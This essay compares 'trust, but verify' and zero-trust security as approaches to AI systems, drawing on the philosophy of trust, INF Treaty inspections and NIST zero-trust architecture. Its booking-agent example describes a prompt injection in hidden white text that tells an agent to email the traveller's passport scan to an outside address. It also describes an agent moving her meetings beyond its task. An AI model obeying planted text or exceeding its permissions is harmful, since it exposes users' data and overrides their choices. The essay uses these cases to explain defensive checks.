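# "Trust, but verify" and zero-trust security as ways of dealing with AI systems

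## What the two rules say and what there is to trust in an AI system

"Trust, but verify" and zero trust are two rules for dealing with a party that may not be reliable. "Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb. US President Ronald Reagan quoted it so often in nuclear talks with the Soviet Union in the 1980s that it came to stand for arms agreements with inspections. Zero trust comes from computer security, where engineers developed it for company networks in which an intruder might already be inside. Governments, companies and researchers now apply both rules to the answers that artificial intelligence (AI) systems give, the actions they take on people's behalf, and the claims that developers and states make about them.

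Under "trust, but verify", one side enters an arrangement expecting the other to keep to it, and uses agreed checks to find out whether it does. Zero-trust security requires each access request to be decided on fresh evidence. The requester's place in the network, the ownership of their machine or an earlier approval is not enough to get access.

Both rules depend on verification, which means comparing a claim or an action with evidence that the counterparty (the state, developer, user or AI model under scrutiny) does not control. Even a detailed statement from a company that its software is safe is not verification, and neither is a line in a model's output saying that it has double-checked the answer. The rules differ on four points.

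| | "Trust, but verify" | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Default before any evidence | Go ahead: the arrangement starts on the expectation of compliance | Refuse: no request goes through until evidence supports it |
| Object of the check | Conduct over a period, set against a commitment | A single request: who is making it, from which device, for what |
| Timing | After the arrangement has begun, at intervals or on suspicion | Before access, and again at later requests |
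| After a failed check | A dispute: questions, demands for correction, perhaps the end of the arrangement | Refusal of that request, often with an alert and narrower access |

Most of the practical difference between the two rules comes from when the check happens. Periodic inspections find violations after they have happened, so "trust, but verify" works best where violations leave traces and take a while to do damage. Inspectors who find a forbidden missile can still insist that it be destroyed, for example, whereas a bank transfer to a thief does its damage immediately. Zero trust checks each request before it is carried out, which means checking every harmless request too. Checking in advance also doesn't help much if the rules allow too much, because harmful requests will then pass.

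Both names are a little misleading. Zero trust removes only implicit trust, meaning permission that follows from a party's location, its owner or an earlier approval, without a fresh check. Someone still has to trust the software that makes the decisions and the people who write its rules. The name "Trust, but verify", by contrast, may suggest more trust than there is. Critics have objected that anyone who really trusted would not need to verify, but whether they are right depends on what trust is.

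### Trust and reliance

People rely on plenty of things and persons they do not trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an influential paper in moral philosophy, gave the case of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will still buy there, and may count on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off. What they rely on then is fear. Trust, in Baier's account, is reliance on another's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, did not trust him in this sense: had he slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". (*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignored the middle term and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal.)

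Baier also held that trust is a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and gives B some discretion in looking after it. Even a child with a letter to post has discretion, because the mailbox may be sealed and the child would then have to do something sensible, such as bring the letter home. B would be little help without discretion, but discretion also lets B harm C and pass the harm off as an honest misjudgement. Discretion has limits, and good will does not excuse B from observing them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has failed as a babysitter, even if he meant it kindly.

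In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as encapsulated interest, a definition quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. On this view, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. A shopkeeper whose living depends on regular customers fits the description, whatever he feels about them.

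The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* sets out the main objections to both accounts. Against Baier, it notes that people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers bear them any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Against Hardin, it describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He serves most of their interests to keep the relationship going, and they cannot see him neglecting the one he ignores. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would disagree if they knew why he treated them well.

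For this comparison, reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, without any view of its motives. Trust means relying on a party partly because one expects it to act well where one does not check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past a certain threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits can rely on the adviser without trusting him.

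Trust and verification can also apply to different parts of the same conduct. Inspectors never see everything, so "trust, but verify" relies on trust for the part they don't check. That part can be quite narrow. Baier noted, for example, that people trust even declared enemies not to shoot at a white flag. Zero trust is meant to make the unchecked part as small as possible.

### Which of the two suits a model

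An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as a paragraph or a piece of code.

Several philosophers have concluded that people can at most rely on an AI system, not trust it. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) responded to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as its makers and the wider system around it. He considered three accounts of trust. The rational account defines trust as a prediction that the other party will perform. An AI system can meet that condition, but Ryan considers a bare prediction to be only reliance. The affective account requires good will, which a system without emotions lacks. The normative account requires a party that others can hold responsible for what it does,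 and Ryan argued that an AI system does not qualify. He worried that talk of trustworthy AI would shift responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws directly on Baier and Hardin to reach a similar conclusion, that if trust requires the right motives, AI does not seem to be an appropriate object of trust.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, so his argument needs a second look now that one model can write, program and operate other software. Pritchard reconsiders the question and argues that an informant worthy of trust must at least believe what he or she tells people. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately and well because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but a pupil who found out would feel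 betrayed. Pritchard thinks a generative model is even less suited to trust than this teacher, because it does not understand its own output and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. He doubts that AI agents will be different, because they extend the same technology.

The premise about understanding is the argument's weak point, and Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers reject it. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that premise alone. Even a model that understood every word would need good will toward its user to meet Baier's condition for trust, or would need to value continuing their relationship to meet Hardin's, and nobody has shown that any model does either. Baier also assumed that normal people notice the cues that mark the limits of what others entrust to them. Only tests can show whether a model responds to the same cues.

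Some writers use the word "trust" more loosely. Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, allows for a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to their users as something like other people. That seems a fair description of how users feel, but it gives them no reason to hand a system a credit card. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) says it is unclear what trusting an AI system means beyond relying on it, and Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument was still going on at the end of that year.

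Pritchard objects even to relying on generative AI as a source of information. He grants that it may give accurate results with high probability, but denies that this is enough. A parachute with a design flaw, for example, might open 99 times in 100 and still come close to failing on every jump. He argues that reliance is appropriate only where the outcome could not easily have failed to occur, and that generative AI does not meet this standard. The standard is probably too demanding for a user who can look up the answer in a minute and loses little if it is wrong. But his argument is a good reason not to skip the check just because the average score is high.

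Baier expressly counted firms and nations among the parties a person can trust. They consist of people with motives, and they can make promises and break them. So where trust in AI makes sense, it is mostly trust in the organisations behind it. Checking can damage that trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy, and a company or a state may well resent inspectors and cooperate less after they leave. Reliance on a model involves no good will that a check could spoil, so a user can test it as often as time and money allow.

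### One booking, three kinds of evidence

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. A tool call is the agent's request to run a program, read data or change something outside the model. A person dealing with an agent may have to decide whether to trust three separate things: a single answer, an action the agent takes with its permissions, and a claim that a developer or a state makes about its AI. Evidence that one of these can be trusted is usually poor evidence for the others.

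Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon that arrives before noon on Tuesday and costs no more than 400 euros. The agent can search the web, read and send her email, edit her calendar and pay with her card.

The agent first tells the traveller that a certain flight lands at 10:40 and that the fare is refundable. She can check this single answer against the airline's timetable and fare conditions without knowing anything about the agent or the company that developed it. Research on how people use AI advice draws the same distinction between attitude and behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as roughly the user's impression of the system, while reliance shows in whether the user accepts or rejects its advice in each case. But if the traveller would have picked the 10:40 flight anyway, her agreement with the agent does not show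 that she relied on it.

When the agent then goes to pay, the timetable is no longer the right evidence. The check now has to cover the amount, the payee and the card in the tool call, and whether all of these fit what she asked for. It has to come before the money leaves, as it would under zero trust.

An outsider may also have interfered. For example, one of the travel pages the agent read might contain a line in white type on a white background that tells any AI system to forward the user's passport scan to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The flight details can be correct even if the agent has emailed the passport scan to that address. An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. Like the babysitter in Baier's example who paints the nursery purple, it might move three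 of the traveller's meetings to make room for a cheaper flight.

Baier thought that a sensible truster who found that only fear of sanctions kept the other party in line would cut that party's discretion to virtually nothing. An agent's good will was never established in the first place, but if the traveller gave the agent no discretion, she would have to book the flight herself. She has to choose which discretion to give it. For instance, she could let it book any flight under 400 euros but not send email or change the calendar.

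The company that sells the agent states on its website that the agent resists planted instructions and that the company keeps no passport data. The traveller could take fifty trips without trouble and learn very little about whether the company keeps passport data, because a copy on a server doesn't affect the bookings. Useful evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as test records that outsiders can reproduce or an auditor's access to the storage systems. Such a promise covers conduct over time and is closer to a treaty commitment than to a payment request. Governments face the same difficulty when one promises another not to train models above an agreed size, since the other side cannot check this by trying the models it is shown and needs evidence about data centres.

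On Hardin's account, the traveller has some reason to be confident that the company will try to get her flights right, because it wants her to come back. She has much less reason to be confident about her passport scan because, like the women in the objection to Hardin, she cannot see whether anyone is neglecting her interest in it.

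## How the INF Treaty turned "trust, but verify" into inspections

"Trust, but verify" began as advice on managing subordinates. In January 1938 the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party passed a resolution condemning local party organisations for persecuting members indiscriminately. Historians regard the resolution as the first step in winding down the Great Purge. On 7 February *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, published an editorial titled "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify". It told officials to trust people while also supervising and helping them, and claimed that only the enemy gained from blind distrust. Two weeks later a Moscow party paper printed the phrase with "but" instead of "and".

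English-language writers often credit the saying to Lenin. His works do not contain this wording, although in 1914 he urged Marxists to put no faith in words and to scrutinise everything. The proverb may not be very old, since Vladimir Dal's huge nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it.

Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture, met Reagan many times between 1984 and 1987. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs, and taught him "trust, but verify", which rhymes in Russian (*doveryai, no proveryai*). Reagan used it again on 8 December 1987, when he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the White House. When Gorbachev remarked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting, Reagan answered that he liked it.

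In 1938 the phrase had described supervision from above. A party official could go through a factory manager's accounts without the manager's consent. Neither nuclear power had such authority over the other, so each had to consent to inspection and accept much the same checks it wanted to make. According to a negotiating history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification around the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The United States presented a draft treaty with a full set of inspections in March 1987.

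### The treaty's checks

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave the two sides three years to destroy the ones they had.

The checks started with an exchange of data. Under the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), each side listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment it possessed on 1 November 1987 and the bases and facilities that held them. It had to update the list when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. It also had to report any movement of a missile within 48 hours after the move ended. The report had to include the missile's location at least once every four days during the move.

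A list like this is only the other side's claim, but it made other evidence easier to interpret. The treaty allowed the remaining missiles to be only at declared locations or in transit between them, so a satellite photograph of a single missile parked in a forest outside those locations would point to a violation without anyone having to count the whole Soviet force.

In July and August 1988 inspectors checked the lists against what they found at the sites. According to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items. A team named its destination only after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get it there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours at the site. They could post people at the exits and look into any building, container or vehicle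 large enough to hold a banned item, with some exceptions for missile canisters.

Commander John C. Williams, a US Navy officer, took a team to six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random, and measured and weighed it. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Later inspectors used these measurements rather than the dimensions the other side had declared.

Inspectors then watched the missiles' destruction. The methods were crude because they were meant to prevent reassembly. For the American Pershing II, crews blew up or burned the rocket stages and crushed the front section. If they burned a stage, an inspector kept it in sight until the fire was out. Crews also had to cut the launcher's chassis in two at a point where it had no joint, since parts separated at a joint can usually be rejoined. The owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance system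 beforehand, so the treaty did not require destroying the nuclear explosives.

The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) puts the final count of destroyed missiles at 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, the mobile missiles with three warheads whose deployment from 1976 had alarmed Western Europe. The American total included 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. Crews destroyed the last missiles in May 1991.

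From then on, the inspectors mainly checked that nobody was bringing the missiles back. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors could choose among missile bases and support facilities on the declared list, including ones that had closed. They could not demand to see unlisted sites, and the treaty exempted research and development launch sites. The host never knew which site would be next, so even a few inspections a year put every eligible site at some risk of a visit.

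Missile factories had a separate arrangement. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at a former Pershing II plant in Magna, Utah. Under the inspection protocol, which is also in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an intermediate-range missile, and had to do so before the shipment reached the gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure it, and take an image of the contents if the host declared a missile inside. Eight times a year they could also look inside a missile's canister. They had to let smaller or lighter vehicles through.

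The remaining check was national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring, such as by satellite. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide missiles from it. For up to three years, either side could also ask six times a year for a view of a base for long-range mobile missiles. The other side then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles outside, and had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request.

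The checks covered some of each other's gaps. The Soviet Union could have hidden an unlisted missile from the baseline inspectors in an undeclared shed. But its crew could not have practised with it outdoors without risking a satellite photograph, and a replacement from Votkinsk would have had to pass the American scales at the gate.

The hosts also took precautions in case the inspectors were collecting other secrets. They could reject individuals on the proposed list and examine all the inspectors' equipment. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. On most inspections, visitors who wanted a photograph had to ask their escort to take it with the visitors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print.

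### How many inspections there were

Official counts of the inspections differ. In the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Ambassador Steven Steiner gave totals of 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The department's fact sheet, released five days before his speech, gave 851 American and 540 Soviet inspections. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet probably lists the joint total as the American figure and the American figure as the Soviet one.

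An earlier count supports Steiner. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks down the first six years by type:

| Type of inspection, to June 1994 | American | Soviet and Russian |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Short-notice (quota) | 105 | 105 |
| Closing of sites | 100 | 27 |
| Continuous monitoring at factory gates | 290 | 279 |
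| Total | 749 | 554 |

Excluding monitoring at the factory gates, the Americans had made 459 inspections. Using their full quota of 80 for the remaining seven years would bring the total to 539, one short of Steiner's figure. The other side had made 275. By Steiner's figures, it made only 36 more and left over half of its remaining quota unused. The totals do not show whether the reason was confidence, money or the break-up of the Soviet Union. In Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), a Russian general put his side's total at 440, which matches neither American version.

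### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The hardest technical problem came from a missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 also travelled by road, in a sealed canister on its launcher, and American negotiators worried that the canister might contain an SS-20 instead. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-20 as hidden inside a slightly larger SS-25, but the official history describes it as hidden inside the canister.

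The protocol allowed inspectors to examine canisters for permitted missiles only from the outside, so they could not settle the matter by opening every one. They could, however, use radiation detectors on the canisters. Dupree pointed out in *Radiation detection in treaty verification* that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

The method used fast neutrons, particles that nuclear warheads give off and that pass through canister walls. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two missiles produced different patterns of neutrons. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of a chapter from the official history, explains how inspectors used the difference.

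In the summer of 1989, Williams led a team that measured the neutrons coming from missile canisters at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. His Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At a converted base, American inspectors then set up their detector outside each canister and compared the result with the benchmark, while Soviet escorts watched and recorded the same data. The missile counted as permitted if the two differed by no more than 50 per cent; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings were, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

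Suppose the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 neutrons in a given time, so that readings from 50 to 150 would pass. If each of an SS-20's three warheads gave off as many neutrons as the SS-25's single warhead, an SS-20 would produce about 300 and fail. Warheads of different designs may emit different numbers of neutrons, so the actual ratio may not have been three to one. But a large gap would explain why the two sides could accept such a loose tolerance, which left room for instrument error and differences between missiles.

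A neutron count would not have revealed an SS-20 with two warheads removed. Opening canisters at random partly addressed this trick. It would probably have missed a single disguised missile among several genuine ones, but the Soviets could not know in advance which canister the Americans would choose.

The Soviet Union owned the missile and the canister, but it could not easily change the reading without adding shielding or tampering with the warheads. The Americans also learned little about the SS-25 from the measurement beyond what they needed to know, which must have made it easier for the Soviets to accept.

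The protocol mentions only "radiation detection devices" and external inspection. The neutron procedure, including the right to open a canister, came from a memorandum that the two sides signed on 21 December 1989, more than 18 months after the treaty took effect. Inspectors used the neutron test at bases in the field. At the Votkinsk gate they had scales, measuring equipment and imaging, and a neutron count would have been useless there for a missile that had not yet received its warhead.

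### How much verification is enough

No set of inspections could find every violation, so governments had to decide how much verification was enough. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States should be able to detect cheating large enough to threaten its security, early enough to respond. The Reagan administration thought this standard had been too lax in practice and asked for "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, who had led the American side in the early INF talks, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

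The two standards are nearly the same on paper. Both allow violations too small to matter, and both require checks that leave time to respond. The administrations differed mostly in the evidence they insisted on. The SALT agreements relied on national technical means, and the INF Treaty added on-site inspectors.

A complete ban also made verification easier, because any intermediate-range missile that an inspector found after May 1991 was a violation. Under the limit of 100 warheads each that the two sides had still been discussing at Reykjavik, an inspector who found a missile would have had to work out whether it put that side over the limit.

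Critics of SALT also thought its defenders had been complacent about deterrence. In *The Verification Issue*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that these defenders assumed the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, and that any gains from secret violations would be too small to matter. The complaint about deterrence was old and serious, but Heritage was campaigning for stricter terms, so its summary of its opponents' views should be read with some caution.

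The strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem in his 1961 article "After detection, what?" He argued that a government thinking of cheating will worry less about getting caught than about what happens next, which may be very little. A government that expects a weak response has little to fear from even excellent detection. The injured government may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its sources, and the violator can dispute whatever does come out. Voters may not want to pay for new weapons, and politicians who negotiated the agreement may not want to admit that it has failed.

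The INF Treaty did not really answer Iklé's question. It set up a Special Verification Commission where either side could raise a complaint, but the commission was a meeting of the parties and could not rule against either of them, and the treaty contained no penalties. A government that could not settle a dispute by talking could tolerate the violation, respond outside the treaty, or withdraw with six months' notice.

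### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, when their 13-year term was up, but the ban had no end date. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* noted that both sides could still use satellites and that American monitors would stay at Votkinsk under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons.

Thirteen years later, in a compliance report of July 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of cheating, and the State Department repeated the accusation in later years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The accusation concerned a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that the 2016 American report concluded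 that the missile had a banned range and that every missile of that type and every launcher for it was therefore illegal. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations, according to Russia Matters, a project on US-Russian relations.

Even if inspections had continued, they might not have caught the 9M729. Monitoring at the factory gates applied to plants that assembled certain ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile. Short-notice inspectors could go only to listed sites. Range was also much harder to establish than the number of warheads in a canister. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, and inspectors could not determine that by looking at the outside of a missile. Inspections might still have helped indirectly, by keeping Russian and American officers in regular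 contact and giving them a routine for clearing up suspicions.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations. His administration also wanted to respond to China, which had never been bound by the treaty and was building up its missiles. According to the 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, the United States suspended its participation and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Russia announced in August 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

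If the American finding was right, the United States detected a significant violation but failed to reverse it in about five years of trying. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build similar missiles, but it also released Russia from the ban. That falls short of Nitze's standard, under which the response should deny the violator the benefit of the violation. The checks of 1988 to 1991 had worked much better, but they were also easier to carry out because both governments wanted the missiles gone.

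### Whether the maxim contradicts itself

Critics of "trust, but verify" think the maxim contradicts itself, because checking on someone shows a lack of trust. Parents who read their teenager's messages, for example, don't trust her, even if they tell her they do.

The usual reply is that trust covers whatever isn't checked. Under the INF Treaty, a lot went unchecked. Inspectors could not visit undeclared sites or research launch sites, most canisters stayed closed, and there were no inspections after 2001. The parents could likewise check that their daughter is home by midnight and trust her about how she spends the evening.

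The reply shows that a government can do both, but not that either government did. The United States could leave parts of the Soviet missile force unchecked because it thought cheating there would gain little and might show up on a satellite photograph. This is reliance without trust, and the treaty required nothing more. Baier's shoppers rely on the poisoner in the same way when they count on the poisoner's fear of the guards.

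Some of the people who carried out the treaty seem to have developed confidence in each other. Tamara McKenna, a US Coast Guard officer who interpreted on 34 inspections, told the official historian that she had expected formality and was surprised by how far the Soviet hosts went to show the teams everything. In December 1988 General Roland Lajoie, who headed the American agency, told a Latvian reporter that inspectors had found the treaty "being fulfilled irreproachably" in about 150 inspections. But both were describing how people behaved in front of inspectors, so their confidence came from verification and is weak evidence about the places they never saw.

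The shrinking quota is weak evidence of trust, even though ten inspections a year leave more unchecked than 20. The negotiators wrote those numbers into the treaty in 1987, before anyone had a record to go on, and there was less to inspect once the missiles were gone. "Rely, but verify" would describe the treaty more accurately than "trust, but verify."

Later American officials replaced the word "trust" in the slogan. In 2013, after the United States and Russia had agreed on a framework for disposing of Syria's chemical weapons, Secretary of State John Kerry said that Reagan's adage needed an update and that the new standard was "verify and verify". In July 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States must "distrust and verify" in its dealings with China.

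Both versions leave some things unchecked, and for those even a suspicious government has to rely on the other side's interests or on its own ability to respond. Announcing distrust may also make the other side less willing to accept verification. American inspectors could stand at the gate in Votkinsk only because the Soviet Union had agreed to let them.

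## How a zero-trust system decides on a request

A company owns its network, so unlike a treaty partner, it can check requests there without another party's consent. But for a long time, most companies checked traffic at the edge of the network and paid much less attention to what happened inside.

### From the firewall to zero trust

In the older design, a firewall between a company's internal network and the internet blocks traffic that its rules do not allow. People and machines inside get broad access. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the design to the late 1980s and 1990s, when companies were connecting their networks to the internet and a few well-known incidents had shown the danger. In 1983, for instance, a group of high-school students got into US Defense Department networks.

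A design that relies on a firewall works badly once an attacker is past it. Suppose a receptionist opens an infected email attachment. The attacker now controls a computer inside the network, and the payroll server may accept connections from it simply because they come from an internal address. The attacker can then try one machine after another, which security engineers call lateral movement. A firewall is also little help against a dishonest employee, who starts on the inside, and it cannot protect a laptop in a hotel or company data on another firm's servers.

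In January 2004 security chiefs from large companies founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down, to campaign for a different design. Howells writes in *World without frontiers* that they had been discussing the idea since the previous summer. According to Spencer and Pizio, one inspiration was a booby-trapped cash canister that stains the banknotes with ink. The stained money is spoiled for the thief wherever he takes it, so the protection doesn't depend on a wall. Similarly, the Forum's first "commandment" is that protection should suit the particular asset at risk. The US military had a similar project called Black Core, which focused on securing individual transactions.

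The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) took up an old comparison between company networks and M&M sweets, which are hard on the outside and soft in the middle. One of his main examples was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him access to clients' passwords and codes, and criminals offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for the criminals kept downloading reports until 2002. The credit bureaus never noticed. One of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, discovered the theft when it looked into its bills and received complaints from victims. The US government estimated that the group stole about 30,000 identities.

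These requests apparently carried valid codes, which gave a firewall little basis for blocking them. The problem was an earlier approval that nobody had rechecked. A device check might have shown that the laptop did not belong to any of the bureaus' customers.

Kindervag also wanted to replace "trust, but verify", which many security staff had adopted as a motto, with "verify and never trust". He quoted Reagan's exchange with Gorbachev at the signing of the INF Treaty, pointed to the laughter in the transcript, and concluded that the two men did not trust each other and that the treaty succeeded because of verification. The laughter is weak evidence of distrust, but he was right that the inspections did not require trust. His main criticism was of his own profession, where he found that people trusted a lot and verified very little because verification was hard. Those people were ignoring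 the second half of the maxim, so their behavior doesn't show that the maxim is wrong.

Google built BeyondCorp, the best-known early zero-trust system. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the project, links its start to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward (2014) explained that an attacker who breaches a firewall has fairly easy access to a company's privileged internal network. In response, Google moved its internal applications to the public internet and stopped treating its office network as privileged.

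Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in a later paper also titled *BeyondCorp*, described how the system worked. Google gave each device a level of access based on its condition. A laptop without a critical security update might reach only the services needed to repair it, and a stolen one could reach nothing. Before switching over, engineers simulated the new rules on records of real traffic to see what would stop working, and found some services still running that Google had supposedly shut down.

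### The seven tenets

In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general description of zero trust as Special Publication 800-207. In it, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out seven tenets, which in plain words are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. This can include employees' own phones if they can reach company data.
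2. Secure all communication, wherever it comes from. A request from a desk at head office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with only the rights that the task needs. Permission to read the staff calendar does not carry over to the payroll.
4. Decide by a policy that takes account of current conditions, such as the state of the device, the time of day and whether the user is behaving as usual.
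5. Monitor the condition of every device. A laptop does not earn trust by belonging to the company, and one with a known security hole may get less access or none.
6. Check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep checking during the session.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

The third tenet includes least privilege, which means giving a party only the access it needs for its current task. All seven tenets rest on a working assumption called "assume breach," which means that engineers design the system as if an attacker were already inside it. For example, two computers in the same office encrypt what they send each other and check each other's identity, because someone may be listening on the office network.

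Rose and colleagues describe the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Even the ideal leaves some implicit trust. They compare a network to an airport, where passengers pass through security once and everyone waiting near the gates is then treated as safe. Zero trust shrinks that waiting area by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource, as if airlines screened passengers at the door of each aircraft. Some trust also persists over time, because permission lasts for a session and, under the third tenet, the evidence behind it may date from "sometime recently" instead of the moment of the request.

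### From the laptop to the database

In a scenario based on an example in the NIST publication, Nina works in human resources and wants to open a colleague's record from her company laptop. NIST calls the combination of Nina, the application she is using and the laptop the "subject". All three matter, because a request made with her password from an unknown computer is different from one made from her own laptop.

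A small program on the laptop picks up the request. This program and a gateway directly in front of the personnel database form the policy enforcement point, which every request must pass through. The enforcement point has information about who is requesting what and can open or close the connection, but it does not decide whether to allow the request.

The gateway forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine for a decision. The policy engine has access to far more information than the gateway: Nina's role and rights, the condition of her laptop, the rules for this database and reports of current attacks. It records its decision in a log.

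If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up the connection. It gives the gateway and the program on the laptop what they need to connect, such as a session key, and encrypted data begins to flow. The database needs very little information about Nina, because it communicates only with the gateway and relies on the other components to have checked her. The administrator closes the connection when she finishes, the session times out or something suspicious happens.

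Messages about permission travel on a separate channel that neither the laptop nor the database can use directly. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over Nina's laptop could try to contact the policy engine or send false instructions to the gateway.

Osborn and colleagues describe how Google's system did part of this work before a request arrived, by continually reassessing each device and setting the highest level of access it could have. When a request came in, the engine could compare that level with the one the application required and check the user's current credentials. Changes usually reached the gateways in less than a second, so Google could block phones with a newly discovered security hole before they made a request.

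### How the trust algorithm weighs the evidence

NIST calls the policy engine's procedure the trust algorithm, though it doesn't involve trust in Baier's sense, which depends on good will. The algorithm takes five kinds of input. The first is the request, which names the resource and gives some details of the software making the request. The second is a database of people and programs, with their rights and sometimes their past behaviour. The third is a database of devices with the known state of each machine, which the system compares with the state it observes now. The fourth is the resource's own minimum requirements, such as a second proof of identity in addition to a password. The fifth is reports about attacks and malicious software in circulation.

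The algorithm can combine these inputs in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and refuses the request if any is not met. A score-based algorithm gives each piece of evidence a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

The following example uses made-up numbers. The system scores each request to the personnel database out of 100. The subject needs more than 70 points to read a record and more than 90 to change one. During working hours, the system gives full points for behaviour until the account has opened 100 records that day, and none after that.

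| Evidence and maximum points (made up) | Nina, whose laptop lacks one update | Thief with Nina's password and one-time code, on his own laptop | Intruder controlling Nina's laptop, after 100 records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proof of identity (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Condition of the device (30) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Usual behaviour (20) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No report of a related attack (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
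| Total | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Result | Can read, cannot change | Refused | Refused |

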